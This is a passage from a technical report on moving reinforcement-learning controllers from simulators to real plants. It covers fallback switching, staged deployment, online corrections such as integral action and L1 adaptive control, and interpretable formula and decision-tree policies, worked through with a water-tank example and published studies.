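If a conventional controller with integral action runs in the background while the policy is in control, its integral term can build up and cause a harmful response when the controller takes over. Suppose a proportional-integral controller has a setpoint of 1.2 m, and the policy holds the tank at 1.3 m for an hour. If the integral term adds 0.01 times the error at each of the 360 steps, it falls by 0.36 m³/s, nine times the valve's full range. When the controller takes over, it shuts the valve and keeps it shut. At a demand of 0.02 m³/s, the level drops below 0.5 m within 90 seconds.

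Bumpless transfer prevents this by matching the new controller's first command to the old one's last. Suppose the policy's last command was 0.025 m³/s and the proportional gain is 0.1. The error is 1.2 − 1.3 = −0.1 m, so the proportional term is −0.01 m³/s. Setting the integral term to 0.035 m³/s makes the first command 0.025 m³/s, and the controller then moves gradually towards its own setpoint.

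Matching the commands is right for a planned handover but dangerous in an emergency. If the policy is filling the tank at 0.04 m³/s and the level is 1.95 m, matching that command would raise the level to 2.10 m. The recoverable set is calculated on the assumption that the trusted controller applies its own command immediately, so the command has to be allowed to jump in an emergency switch.

### The Darmstadt fallback

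The heating network at Darmstadt used a simpler version of this scheme. The learned policy overwrote the supervisory rules stored in the plant's programmable controller. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer storage left its permitted range, the building automation system restored the rules. The range was 45 to 85 °C when the network supplied production and 40 to 85 °C when it supplied only the building. The policy resumed once the temperature was back in range. A handover changed only the supervisory decisions, not the local control.

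This fallback acts after a limit has been broken, whereas a Simplex switch acts beforehand. Acting late can be acceptable on a slow heating network if a small excursion does no damage, but not for a tank about to overflow. Lademann and colleagues describe no separate threshold for returning control to the policy, so it could in principle repeatedly push the temperature out of range. They don't report how often the fallback acted.

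The limits were also too wide to protect the quality of supply. In production mode the target was 70 °C at the top of the buffer storage, while the fallback's lower limit was 45 °C in the middle. The network could therefore run several degrees too cold, as it did under the policy, without triggering the fallback.

### When the fallback is weak

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) shows in simulation how much the quality of the fallback matters. In this training method, a recovery controller takes over whenever a robot leaves a chosen region around its upright pose. In one experiment, the team trained a two-legged walker with different recovery controllers. They first tested each controller from 200 states in which the walker was about to fall and recorded how often it prevented the fall.

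| Recovery controller | Average falls during training | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37,954 | 848 |
| Prevents 97% of falls in the test | 9,634 | 636 |
| Prevents 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| Prevents 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

The two weaker controllers led to roughly three times as many falls as having none, although each could prevent more than half of the falls in the test. The rewards show that the walkers trained with them learned almost nothing, so these walkers probably kept needing rescue. The result therefore applies most directly to policies that learn on the plant, and less to a fixed policy that is already trained.

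With a fixed policy, a weak fallback can also increase failures if the switch triggers too readily. Suppose the switch triggers 1,000 times, and the policy would have failed in only 100 of those cases. A fallback that succeeds 72% of the time would fail in 280.

An imperfect fallback can still help. On a simulated four-legged robot, SafeExplorer cut falls from about 37,600 to 866, even though the recovery controller succeeded in only 70 to 91% of cases. SafeExplorer trained the policy to imitate only the successful recoveries, and variants without this selection did much worse.

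An earlier trigger for the walker combined height and tilt into one distance from the upright pose. A walker that collapsed straight down reached the ground at a distance of about 0.55, but the permitted distance grew beyond that during training. In those runs, 61% of the falls happened in episodes where the trigger never fired. Scaling height and tilt so that both reached about 1 at the point of falling fixed the problem.

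Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring a recovery controller's success rate before using it. Engineers could do the same for a plant's PID controller by starting simulated runs from the states where control would switch to it. They would need this test even if the PID controller had run well for years, because it would mostly have operated in conditions produced by its own control. The zero-failure rule gives the number of successful recoveries they would need, though the result would apply to the plant only as far as the simulator is accurate.

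### Giving the policy control in stages

Sha and colleagues already proposed a gradual start in 1995. The new controller first receives live data while engineers monitor its output without using it. Once the output has settled, the system switches the old controller off and the new one on. On a plant, engineers can add two stages between these steps:

| Stage | Who decides | Evidence it gives | What it leaves untested |
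|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The incumbent controller | Timing, sensor connections, and how often the two controllers disagree | How the plant responds to the policy |
| Operator advice | An operator who reviews each suggestion | Results of the suggestions that operators accept | Rejected suggestions and fast reactions |
| Narrow setpoint limits | The policy, within a small band | The plant's real response, including delays and oscillation | Behaviour outside the band |
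| Closed loop | The policy, with a fallback | Performance and violations in normal operation | Rare conditions that haven't occurred yet |

Shadow running can't reveal that the one-step tank policy oscillates. The incumbent controller controls the level, so the delayed effects of the policy's own commands never feed back into its inputs.

Narrow limits on the policy's setpoints can provide a guarantee as well as evidence. Suppose the policy can only choose setpoints from 1.1 to 1.3 m, and the gentle controller follows them. If the model is exact and the level starts between 1.0 and 1.4 m, it stays in that range whatever setpoints the policy chooses. The limits also restrict how much the policy can improve performance.

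Evidence from closed-loop operation accumulates slowly. If each run lasts a day, the 459 clean runs needed for a 1% bound take 459 days. If the fallback is active during those days, the result applies to the policy and the fallback together.

Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical producer, has so far used its models only to advise operators. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, reports that the company uses models based on more than a million precalculated simulations at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. The models recommend operating conditions within seconds, and operators review the recommendations before changing anything. In a distillation process that separates 1-butene, average daily steam use fell by 6% after the company introduced an operator dashboard in late 2024, and the product stayed within its specifications.

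This is useful evidence that advice can help at a working plant. However, the figure comes from the company's own researchers and compares steam use before and after the change, so differences in feed or output may explain part of it. It also doesn't show what would happen if the models controlled the column directly, because operators could reject bad suggestions. Evonik is developing a way to transfer the results to its control systems automatically. A record of every suggestion, the operator's decision and the outcome would help show whether the plant is ready for that.

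### Can operators take over?

Some plants rely on the operator as the last fallback, which works only if the operator has enough time to act. If the tank level starts at its setpoint of 1.2 m, full inflow and the lowest demand raise it past 2.0 m within a minute. Operators of a heating network have longer, because temperatures change slowly. On a tokamak, only an automatic fallback is fast enough.

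The operator also needs to understand the state the policy has left the plant in. At Darmstadt, the policy ran the heat storage and power units very differently from the rules operators knew. Lademann and colleagues worry that such unfamiliar behaviour could make operators less willing to accept the policy. It could also make a takeover harder, but neither their study nor the published account of Evonik's system gives measurements of how quickly or how well operators take over.

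Operators may also lose practice. If a policy runs a plant 99% of the time, an operator who works 1,800 hours a year spends about 18 of them without it, probably during faults. Advisory systems should preserve more skill because operators still make the changes, unless they start approving every suggestion without checking it. Sites could schedule regular periods without the policy and use a training simulator to measure how long operators take to notice and correct a bad command.

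## How can a running controller correct for errors in its simulator?

Many simulator errors are too mild to justify switching to a fallback controller. The policy still keeps the plant safe, but the plant settles away from its target or responds differently than in training. A correction that runs alongside the policy can use measurements from the plant to reduce these deviations. The simplest correction adds one term to the command, while the most demanding ones estimate how the plant differs from the simulator and adapt the policy to those differences.

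### Integral action

Suppose the water tank's policy is

u = 0.02 − 0.02(h − 1.2),

where h is the level in metres. In a simulator with an accurate valve and a demand of 0.02 m³/s, the level settles at the setpoint of 1.2 m. But the real valve delivers only 80% of the commanded flow. To match demand, the policy has to command 0.025 m³/s, and it does so only when the level is 0.25 m too low. The level therefore settles at 0.95 m.

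Integral action, as in a PID controller, removes this offset by adding a term z:

u = 0.02 − 0.02(h − 1.2) + z, with next z = z + k(1.2 − h).

The level settles at 1.2 m once z reaches 0.005 m³/s, the extra command the faulty valve needs. The method works without anyone knowing the cause. With an accurate valve and a leak of 0.005 m³/s, z would settle at the same value.

The gain k sets how quickly the integral term corrects the level. With k = 0.0004, the level rises from 0.95 m to within 1 cm of the setpoint in about 21 minutes, without overshoot. A larger k speeds up the correction, but from k = 0.02 upwards the level oscillates and never settles. If new inflow arrives one step late, that limit falls to just under 0.01. Adding an integral term can therefore destabilise a policy that was stable without it.

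Integral action also removes only the measured error. If the gauge reads 5 cm too high, the real level settles at 1.15 m. For the same reason, integral action would not correct the constant sensor offset suspected at DIII-D.

### Windup

An actuator at its limit can't reduce the error any further, but the integral term keeps growing. Engineers call this windup.

Suppose a maintenance crew lowers the tank's level to 0.9 m and closes the pipes on both sides for an hour, but leaves the controller on. The error is 0.3 m at each of the 360 steps, so z grows from 0.005 to 0.048 m³/s. The command reaches the valve's limit of 0.04 m³/s after 75 steps, but z keeps growing for the remaining 285. When the crew reopens the pipes, the level rises by 6 cm per step. z is so large that the valve stays fully open even after the level passes the setpoint, and the level exceeds 2.0 m after 190 seconds.

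The simplest remedy is to stop updating z while the valve is at its limit. In this example z then stops at 0.014 m³/s, and the level peaks at about 1.55 m. Some overshoot remains because z grew for 75 steps while the pipes were closed and commands had no effect. Pausing the integral term during the maintenance would have avoided this remaining overshoot.

### The EXL-50U tokamak

Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined a learned policy with integral action in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*. EXL-50U is a compact tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN. Its tall, narrow plasmas are vertically unstable, so a small displacement grows exponentially unless a coil pushes the plasma back. In one series of 251 discharges, 38% ended in a disruption (a sudden loss of the plasma), and uncontrolled vertical movement caused 77% of those disruptions.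 The machine's PID controller holds some plasmas within millimetres, but others oscillate by about 5 cm.

The team rebuilt past discharges as simulators. Each simulator uses a circuit model to calculate the currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma, and recomputes the model's matrices from that discharge's data every 10 milliseconds. To check the simulators, the team ran the PID controller in simulations of two discharges and compared the results with the recordings. In one simulation the plasma swung widely or escaped, although the real plasma had only oscillated. The match improved after the team added noise and multiplied the simulated position signal by 2.3 for that discharge and 2.6 for the other. Because the team fitted these factors to each discharge separately, the match is only limited evidence that the simulator could predict a new discharge.

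The policy reads the plasma's vertical position and sets the voltage of one coil circuit. The team trained it on a single discharge for 100,000 steps, or 10 seconds of plasma time. They then tested it in a simulator of a different discharge, where the target rose by 50 mm, held steady and returned within a quarter of a second. They measured the error with an index that gives later errors more weight.

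| Controller (simulated) | Time-weighted error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Typical coil voltage (V, root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 6.67 | 35.7 |
| LQR | 96.07 | 37.7 |
| LQR with integral term | 9.20 | 36.8 |
| Learned policy | 14.14 | 24.4 |
| Learned policy with integral term | 3.06 | 30.3 |

Without the integral term, the learned policy had about twice the error of PID. Adding the term cut the policy's error by 78% and raised the voltage by 24%. The term helped LQR even more, because LQR alone left a large constant offset.

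On the machine, the learned policy took over in more than ten discharges and kept the plasma stable during each planned test window. For seven of them, Xing and colleagues compared the PID controller in the 100 milliseconds before the takeover with the policy in the 100 milliseconds after it. The mean position error was typically 1 to 5 mm under both controllers, and the policy used less voltage in all seven discharges. Because PID always ran first, a steady change in the plasma could account for part of the voltage difference. The policy's seven comparison windows total only 0.7 seconds.

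These tests don't show what the integral term contributes on the real machine. Xing and colleagues label the controller used in those tests as the policy without the term, but they leave unclear whether the term was active. They also report no discharges that compare the controller with and without it, so the 78% improvement has been shown only in simulation.

In one discharge, the policy stayed in control for another 100 milliseconds while the plasma current ramped down. The plasma drifted away from its target and the oscillations grew. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the change in the plant and expect to need a more robust design or online identification, which is described later in this section. An integral term can remove a constant offset, but it can't restore stability when a change in the plant's response has made the loop unstable.

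### Changing the target instead of the command

If a policy takes the setpoint as an input, engineers can correct the setpoint instead of the command. *Adviser-Actor-Critic* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) does this with an adviser, a PID controller that uses the real error to give the policy a "fake goal". On the tank with the 80% valve, the policy always settles 0.25 m below its target. An adviser with integral action would raise the target to 1.45 m, so the level would settle at 1.2 m.

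Shifting the target by the remaining error works if the plant follows changes in its target closely enough. Suppose raising the target by 1 cm raises the settled level by b cm. Each shift then leaves a fraction 1 − b of the error, so repeated shifts remove it for any b between 0 and 2. On the tank, b is 1, so one shift is enough. For plants with several linked outputs, a similar condition guarantees that the error eventually vanishes, but the total error can grow first, contrary to Chen and colleagues' claim that it shrinks at every shift.

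The fake goal can also fall outside the range used in training. For a real setpoint of 1.9 m, the tank's adviser would need a target of 2.15 m, which is above the safety limit and may not have appeared in training.

Chen and colleagues derive stability conditions for an adviser that runs continuously. They treat each output as a separate second-order system and find that the integral gain must be positive and smaller than the product of two other positive gains. Those two gains combine the adviser's settings with the plant's response under the policy. A neural policy on a real machine fits this model only approximately, so the conditions can guide tuning but don't guarantee stability.

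In simulation, the adviser reduced the remaining error on a mass with a spring, a robot arm and a quadcopter. In the hardware test, a 1.4 kg quadcopter had to roll from 0 to 5 degrees, and it reached the target only with the adviser. This test covered a single manoeuvre, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the adviser acts during training or only afterwards, so the improvement may come partly from different training.

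A third option is to give the policy the accumulated error as an extra input, as Tracey and colleagues did at TCV. Chen and colleagues argue that this makes the policy's task more complex and can cause overshoot. Engineers can also build the PID form into the policy itself, which a later section covers.

### Estimating the mismatch and cancelling it

Integral action responds only after an error has built up. A disturbance observer can respond sooner because it compares each measurement with a model's prediction. It treats the difference as an unknown disturbance and adjusts the command to cancel it. L1 adaptive control follows the same plan. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control*, add it to a finished policy without retraining. They write the real plant as

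ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + σ,

where f and g come from the simulator's model and σ is everything the model gets wrong. The correction has four parts:

1. A predictor runs the model alongside the plant, using the command actually sent and the latest estimate of σ.
2. An estimator turns the prediction error into a new estimate. With sampling time T, the estimate is −a/(e^(aT) − 1) times the predicted state minus the measured state, where a is a positive constant. For small aT, this is roughly the prediction error divided by T, with its sign reversed.
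3. A low-pass filter removes fast changes from the part of the estimate that the actuators can cancel.
4. The controller subtracts the filtered estimate from the policy's command.

On the tank, a simplified version corrects the error faster than the integral term does. Suppose the valve starts delivering only 80% of the commanded flow while the level is 1.2 m and demand is 0.02 m³/s. The policy commands 0.02 m³/s and the model predicts no change, but the level falls by 2 cm, so 0.004 m³/s of inflow must be missing. If the filter moves the correction halfway to the latest estimate at each step, the level never falls more than 3.6 cm below the setpoint and is back within 1 cm after three minutes. With the integral term and k = 0.0004, the level falls by 19 cm and takes 23 minutes to recover. A larger k would narrow the gap but cause overshoot.

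The filter protects against model errors that distort the disturbance estimate. Suppose the valve is accurate, but new inflow arrives one step late and the predictor's model has no delay. Every change in the command then shows up in the estimate as a disturbance. If the controller cancels the whole estimate at once, the level oscillates more and more widely until the valve reaches its limits. With the halfway filter, the oscillation dies out.

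### Which errors can it cancel?

The method can cancel matched errors, which are errors that act on the plant in the same way as its actuators. The weak valve and a leak in the tank are both matched, because extra inflow makes up for either. If the valve instead fills an upper tank that drains into a lower one, a leak in the lower tank is unmatched. Extra inflow changes the upper level first and reaches the lower tank only later, so no command can cancel the leak directly. Wind pushing a drone sideways is also unmatched, since the drone has to tilt before its rotors can push back.

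Even a matched error can be too large for the actuator to correct, as with the tank's worn pump. The estimator also cannot detect a constant gauge offset, and neither can the prediction monitor described in the previous section.

Cheng and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error. After the first sampling interval, the bound shrinks towards zero as the interval's length, T, shrinks. Measurement noise and computing speed limit how far engineers can reduce T. The proof assumes that the states and commands stay within a fixed region, so it doesn't show that the correction will keep them there.

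### The Pendubot experiments

The first tests of L1 control around learned policies were simulations. In *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a cart-pole policy with L1 correction still worked when the cart was six times as heavy as in training. The correction also kept a quadrotor close to its ideal path when propellers lost power or its mass increased. It helped less in wind, as expected from the distinction between matched and unmatched errors.

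The same group then tested the method on a Pendubot, a machine with two linked arms and a motor only at the first joint. The policy had to swing both arms up and balance them. The six test scenarios included the unmodified machine, a motor at 50% or 60% of its strength, added weights, and a rubber band pulling on the joint between the arms.

| Policy | Scenarios passed alone | Scenarios passed with L1 correction |
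|---|---|---|
| Trained with PILCO, a method that learns a model of the plant | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Trained with SAC, a standard method that learns no model | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Trained with SAC and domain randomisation | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

This is good evidence that the correction works on a small machine, since it helped three differently trained policies. The one remaining failure occurred with a motor at half strength and 450 g of added weight. Weight on the second arm causes an unmatched error, and the weakened motor also had less torque left for corrections.

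The policy trained with domain randomisation already reacted strongly to errors, and the team had to lower the filter's bandwidth on the unmodified physical machine to prevent large vibrations.

Cheng and colleagues recommend combining the two methods. Domain randomisation would prepare the policy for unmatched errors, and the L1 correction would handle the matched ones during operation. Training would then need a narrower range of simulators, which is useful because their policies became worse when they widened the range too far.

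They also compare their method with earlier work that put other corrections around learned policies. By their account, the earlier disturbance observer could not handle an actuator of unknown strength. Model reference adaptive control, a related method that adjusts estimates of unknown parameters, could not handle disturbances that change with time. Both studies used only simulations. Engineers had flown aircraft with L1 corrections around conventional controllers before the technique was used with learned policies.

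### Identifying the plant while it runs

Cancelling the mismatch makes the plant behave more like the simulator. In online identification, the controller instead estimates the plant's parameters from recent data and adapts to them. On the tank, it could estimate what fraction of the commanded flow the valve delivers and divide the policy's command by that fraction.

Estimating the valve fraction takes time because measurements are noisy. Suppose a meter measures demand exactly, but each level reading can be off by up to 1 cm in either direction. At a command of 0.02 m³/s, the level change over one step gives the valve fraction to within 0.2, while the total change over 20 steps gives it to within 0.01.

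The data must also contain enough variation. If the level is steady at a command of 0.025 m³/s and a demand of 0.02 m³/s, the valve could be delivering 80% of the commanded flow, or it could be accurate while the tank leaks 0.005 m³/s. More data from the same steady state can't separate these explanations. Data at a higher demand can. At 0.03 m³/s, keeping the level steady takes a command of 0.0375 m³/s if the valve is weak and 0.035 m³/s if the tank leaks.

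Conventional controllers already use online identification on large machines. Xing and colleagues cite work on EAST, another Chinese tokamak, where a neural network estimates the plasma's response during a discharge and retunes an LQR controller.

### Latent-context policies

With a learned policy, engineers don't have to choose the parameters themselves. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, train a second network, called an encoder, across many randomised simulators. The encoder summarises recent steps, including the states, actions, rewards and safety costs, as a short list of numbers called the latent context, which the policy takes as an extra input. Both networks stay fixed during operation, and only the context changes as data arrives.

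Han and Feng give a simple argument for why a policy needs this information. Suppose two plants can be in the same state but need opposite actions, and the wrong action adds a loss of δ in either plant. A policy without context picks the right action for the first plant with probability p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)δ in the first plant and pδ in the second. These losses sum to δ, so one of them is at least δ/2, however much training data the policy had.

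The context is unreliable at first because the encoder has little data. Han and Feng therefore make the policy more cautious at the start. Their training method predicts a distribution of future costs for each action. Early in operation, the controller adjusts actions using the average of only the highest costs in this distribution. The controller includes more of the distribution as data accumulates, which makes the policy less cautious.

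### A safety bound that improves with data

For the policy without this extra caution, Han and Feng give the bound

expected cost ≤ d + L_c ε(N).

Here d is the cost limit used in training, N is the number of steps recorded on the real plant, and ε(N) is the average distance between the estimated context and the true one. The constant L_c limits how much the cost can change per unit of that distance. If d = 10 and L_c = 4, the expected cost can be up to 12 when ε(N) = 0.5, and up to 10.4 when ε(N) = 0.1. The cautious version meets the original limit if its caution lowers the cost by at least L_c ε(N).

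The proof assumes its most important step, that ε(N) goes to zero as N grows. It gives no rate, so an engineer can't use the theorem to work out how many hours of plant data are enough. Han and Feng estimate ε, L_c and the effect of caution from simulations, then assume that these estimates also hold on the plant with a stated probability. The theorem guarantees that a suitable level of caution exists after some minimum amount of data, but it doesn't cover the period before that, when the estimate is worst.

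The bound also requires the family of simulators used in training to include the plant, and the policy to meet the cost limit everywhere in that family. Suppose the tank's simulators vary the valve from 70% to 100% but never include a leak. At steady demand, the encoder may mistake a leaking tank for one with an 80% valve. When demand rises to 0.03 m³/s, a policy that relies on this context and the demand meter commands 0.0375 m³/s instead of the 0.035 m³/s needed, and the level rises by 1.25 cm in the next step. More data doesn't fix this, because no context in the family describes the real tank. Engineers could at least tell that the family is too narrow if prediction errors remained under every context.

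Han and Feng tested the method only in simulation. In one task, a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 10:

| Method | Average cost on new simulated plants | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.62 | 91.43 |
| Domain randomisation | 35.92 | 83.17 |
| SPiDR, the cautious training method mentioned earlier | 11.20 | 43.44 |
| Latent context without extra caution | 10.12 | 54.21 |
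| Latent context with extra caution | 8.86 | 49.59 |

Only the full method kept the average cost below the limit, and its reward was much lower than that of ordinary training. Most of the reduction in cost came with the latent context, and the extra caution brought the cost under the limit. Some of the test plants had masses and other parameters outside the training ranges, so the method tolerated a limited breach of its main assumption. But the tests varied the same kinds of parameters as training, and none added a new mechanism. Each test plant also stayed constant, unlike the plasma during the current ramp-down at EXL-50U.

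### Choosing a correction

| Method | Speed | Data needed from the plant | Main stability risk | Available guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integral action | Slow, since the error has to accumulate | The measured error | Windup, or too high a gain on a plant with delay | No constant measured error, if the loop is stable and the actuator has capacity left |
| Adviser that changes the target | Similar to integral action | The measured error | Windup, and targets outside the training range | Stability for a simplified linear model |
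| Disturbance observer or L1 control | Often a few samples | Measurements of every state in the model | Delay, noise or a filter that reacts too fast | For L1, a bound on the estimation error within a fixed region |
| Online identification or latent context | Depends on noise and on how much the data varies | Many varied steps, and for Han and Feng's method also rewards and costs | Confident adaptation to the wrong plant | For Han and Feng's method, a bound on expected cost if the plant is in the trained family |

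For a slow plant with a constant offset, integral action is the obvious first choice because it is simple and engineers know how to tune it. L1 control suits fast machines with a good model and sensors for every state, which many process plants lack. Latent context is worth its extra complexity when plants differ in ways that call for different behaviour, such as heating networks with different storage tanks. Computing time can also limit the choice. Han and Feng's controller needs almost 4 milliseconds per step on a desktop computer with a graphics card, which is negligible on a heating network but about 40 times too long for EXL-50U's control cycle.

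### Adding a correction to a tested controller

All these corrections change the controller, so a certificate for the policy alone doesn't cover the policy and correction together. With integral action, for example, the same tank level can lead to different commands, depending on past errors. A proof therefore has to treat z as an extra state, and simulated tests have to run with the correction switched on.

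If the plant also has a safety filter, the filter should act last, with a margin for valve error. Suppose the level is 1.95 m, the filter permits an inflow of 0.02 m³/s, and the correction for the weak valve then adds 0.005 m³/s to the command. The weak valve delivers only 0.02 m³/s, so the tank stays within its limit. But if a crew has just replaced the valve and the correction hasn't faded yet, the inflow is 0.025 m³/s and the level can reach 2.025 m.

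The correction then needs to receive the command the filter sent. Suppose the policy requests 0.04 m³/s and the filter reduces it to 0.02. A predictor given only the original request would attribute the missing 0.02 m³/s to a plant fault, and the correction would request more inflow while the tank is nearly full.

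## Do controllers written as equations or decision trees transfer better?

The corrections in the previous section leave the policy unchanged, and the policy is usually a neural network with too many weights for anyone to read. Engineers can instead train an interpretable controller, whose rule is short enough to read and check. The rule may be an equation, like the gentle tank policy, which simplifies to u = 0.14 − 0.1h. It may also be a decision tree, a set of yes/no tests on the measurements that leads to a command. A small tree for the tank would be "if the level is below 1.2 m, command 0.03 m³/s; otherwise, command 0.01 m³/s."

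Supporters of such controllers claim four benefits, each of which needs a different test.

| Claimed benefit | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Engineers can spot errors before deployment | Readers who find known faults in a controller |
| Simple rules exploit the simulator's faults less | A simple and a complex policy trained on the same simulator, then run on the same plant |
| Small rules are easier to verify | Proofs, or proof times, for both kinds of policy |
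| Engineers can retune the rule on site | Engineers who change a learned rule at the plant and measure the result |

### Searching for a formula

Genetic programming finds formulas by a kind of artificial breeding. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, used it at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich to learn controllers from recorded data. They first trained neural networks on the records to predict the system's next state, then used these networks as the simulator for the search:

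1. The program generates up to 1,000 random formulas from measurements, constants and operations such as addition, division and "if".
2. It runs each formula in the learned simulator from a fixed set of starting states and adds up the rewards.
3. It draws three formulas at random, keeps the best, and swaps parts between two such winners. For example, replacing the 0.14 in 0.14 − 0.1h with the demand d from another formula gives d − 0.1h.
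4. It makes small random changes to the constants in the best formulas and keeps the changes that help.
5. After 1,000 rounds, it returns the best formula it has found at each level of complexity.

Complexity is a weighted count of symbols. Each variable, constant, plus, minus or multiplication counts 1, each division 2 and each "if" 5, so the tank formula scores 5. Engineers can change these weights to suit what they find readable.

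The resulting list shows how much performance improves with each increase in complexity. For balancing a cart-pole, formulas with a complexity below 5 did much worse than a neural policy on the learned simulator. Formulas with a complexity of 13 or more did almost as well, with a median penalty of at most 27.5, compared with 27.1 for the neural policy. Ten independent searches also produced formulas that used the same measurements in similar proportions, which suggests that the formulas reflect the task and not just chance.

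### Reading a formula aloud

In a later study of the cart-pole, Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020), in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, give this formula for the push on the cart:

push = 6.98θ + 2ω + s + 0.94v,

where θ is the pole's angle from upright, ω its angular speed, s the cart's distance from the centre of the track and v the cart's speed. An engineer might read it like this: "Push the cart in the direction the pole is leaning, and push harder if the pole is falling quickly. Being 0.7 m off centre counts about as much as a lean of 6 degrees."

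Because of the plus sign before s, the controller pushes a cart that is right of centre further to the right. This tips the pole to the left, and the cart then has to follow the pole back towards the centre. The LQR controller in the same study has the same signs. A reader without control experience might take the plus sign for a mistake and change it, making the cart-pole unstable.

The formula also shows how the controller would respond to a sensor fault. The controller has no integral term, so if the angle sensor reads 0.05 radians (3 degrees) when the pole is upright, the push is zero only when 6.98 × 0.05 + s = 0. The cart therefore settles 0.35 m from the centre.

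For a real cart-pole, the search returned a less tidy formula:

push = 25θₜ − θₜ₋₉/(0.65 + ωₜ₋₈) + sₜ₋₇ + vₜ₋₁,

where the subscripts count time steps. Hein and colleagues point out the strong angle term and the delayed position. A careful reader would also notice the division. If ω was close to −0.65 eight steps ago, the second term becomes enormous. Here ω is the change in angle per step, so with angles in radians the pole would have to fall 37 degrees in one step. A balanced pole never does that, but a glitch in a cheap angle sensor could produce such a reading. An engineer could remove the risk by replacing the denominator with a constant 0.65, which changes little near balance.

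### Training a decision tree

Decision trees are harder to train than neural networks. The usual training methods adjust a network's weights in small steps, but moving a tree's threshold slightly may change nothing or send many states down a different branch.

Distillation avoids this by training a network first and then a tree that imitates it. The best-known method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018. Its network estimates the long-term value of each action, and the tree learns to choose the same actions. VIPER gives more weight to states where a wrong choice would do more harm, because a tree with a small average error can still make a serious one. On the tank, commanding 0.005 m³/s too much is harmless at 1.2 m, but at 1.95 m, where the limit is 0.02 m³/s, it can cause an overflow.

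In 2017, Hein and colleagues fitted formulas to imitate a neural policy's commands without such weights. These formulas did nearly as well as directly trained ones on a simple task in which a weak car has to climb a hill. They did clearly worse on the cart-pole and failed completely on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated system with the delays, noise and hidden states common in industry.

Direct methods optimise the tree itself. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, in which the tree always acts with hard thresholds. SYMPOL treats each threshold as if it were a smooth curve only when calculating how to improve the tree. The trained tree therefore controls the system directly, with no loss from conversion.

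Marton and colleagues measured that loss as the drop in reward between the trained policy and the final tree, divided by the typical spread of the rewards. Values above 0.8 count as large. The drop was 2.5 to 3.4 for distilled trees and about zero for SYMPOL. The final rewards on five simulated control tasks were closer (higher is better):

| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled tree, depth 8 | Neural policy |
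|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Two-link swing-up | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Hill climb | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Lunar lander | −57 | −150 | 241 |

Direct training doesn't always produce the better tree. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) limited trees to 16 leaves (a leaf is an end point that holds a command). On a pendulum with only two possible torques, their direct method scored −628, while VIPER scored −207 and a neural policy −149. On the cart-pole, the direct method scored 494 and VIPER 367. The better method evidently depends on the task, and on the harder tasks both kinds of tree can perform much worse than a network.

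### Do short formulas exploit the simulator less?

The Siemens studies are the main evidence that interpretable controllers transfer better. In 2017, Hein and colleagues tested their formulas and neural policies on learned simulators and then on the benchmarks that had supplied the training data. The neural policy was slightly better on the learned cart-pole simulator. On the benchmark, the median formula outperformed the network at complexities of 11 and above, although the network's complexity would be 2,471 on the same scale. The ranking reversed in the same way on the Industrial Benchmark, where the network's complexity would be 43,617. Hein and colleagues conclude that the networks had begun to fit the errors of the learned simulators, and that short formulas were less able to do so.

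The 2020 study compared eight methods on the simulated cart-pole, all using the same 10,000 recorded steps. Lower penalties are better.

| Method | Readable? | Penalty on the learned simulator | Penalty on the benchmark | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning on the learned simulator at every step | No | 1.25 | 4.20 | 2.95 |
| Neural network that estimates action values | No | 2.71 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
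| Neural policy | No | 1.83 | 2.83 | 1.00 |
| Formula from genetic programming | Yes | 1.88 | 2.71 | 0.83 |
| Fuzzy rules, tuned constants | Yes | 1.82 | 2.69 | 0.87 |
| Fuzzy rules from genetic programming | Yes | 1.81 | 2.80 | 0.98 |
| PID | Yes | 2.03 | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| LQR | Yes | 2.23 | 3.01 | 0.78 |

(Fuzzy rules are if-then rules with gradual boundaries.)

The planner is the clearest case of exploiting the learned simulator. It could choose any commands that looked good there, so it scored best in the simulator and second worst on the benchmark. The formula beat the neural policy by only about 4% on the benchmark. That advantage is larger than the variation between the ten repetitions would explain, but readability alone does not explain it, since the penalties of PID and the fuzzy rules from genetic programming rose by almost as much as the neural policy's.

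These benchmarks are computer programs, although the 2020 study calls its benchmark the "real system". The mismatch between model and benchmark came from fitting the model to limited data. No mechanism was missing from the training records, and nothing wore out between training and testing.

A short formula can limit the effect of small local errors in the simulator, because it can't respond to an odd bump at one particular level and speed. Being short doesn't protect it against a mechanism missing from the simulator, such as a delay in the inflow. The tank policy u = 0.26 − 0.2h corrects the whole error in one step and oscillates when inflow arrives late, though it is as short as the gentle policy.

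The physical cart-pole had an ultrasonic position sensor and a low-cost angle sensor, both noisy. Hein and colleagues trained a simulator on about 17,000 steps recorded while a person drove the cart with a game pad. They then searched for a formula, and the first one they tried balanced the pole. They ran no neural policy on the machine and published no scores for the formula. The experiment therefore shows that a learned formula can work on hardware, but not that it transfers better than a network.

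### Decision trees on four house circuits

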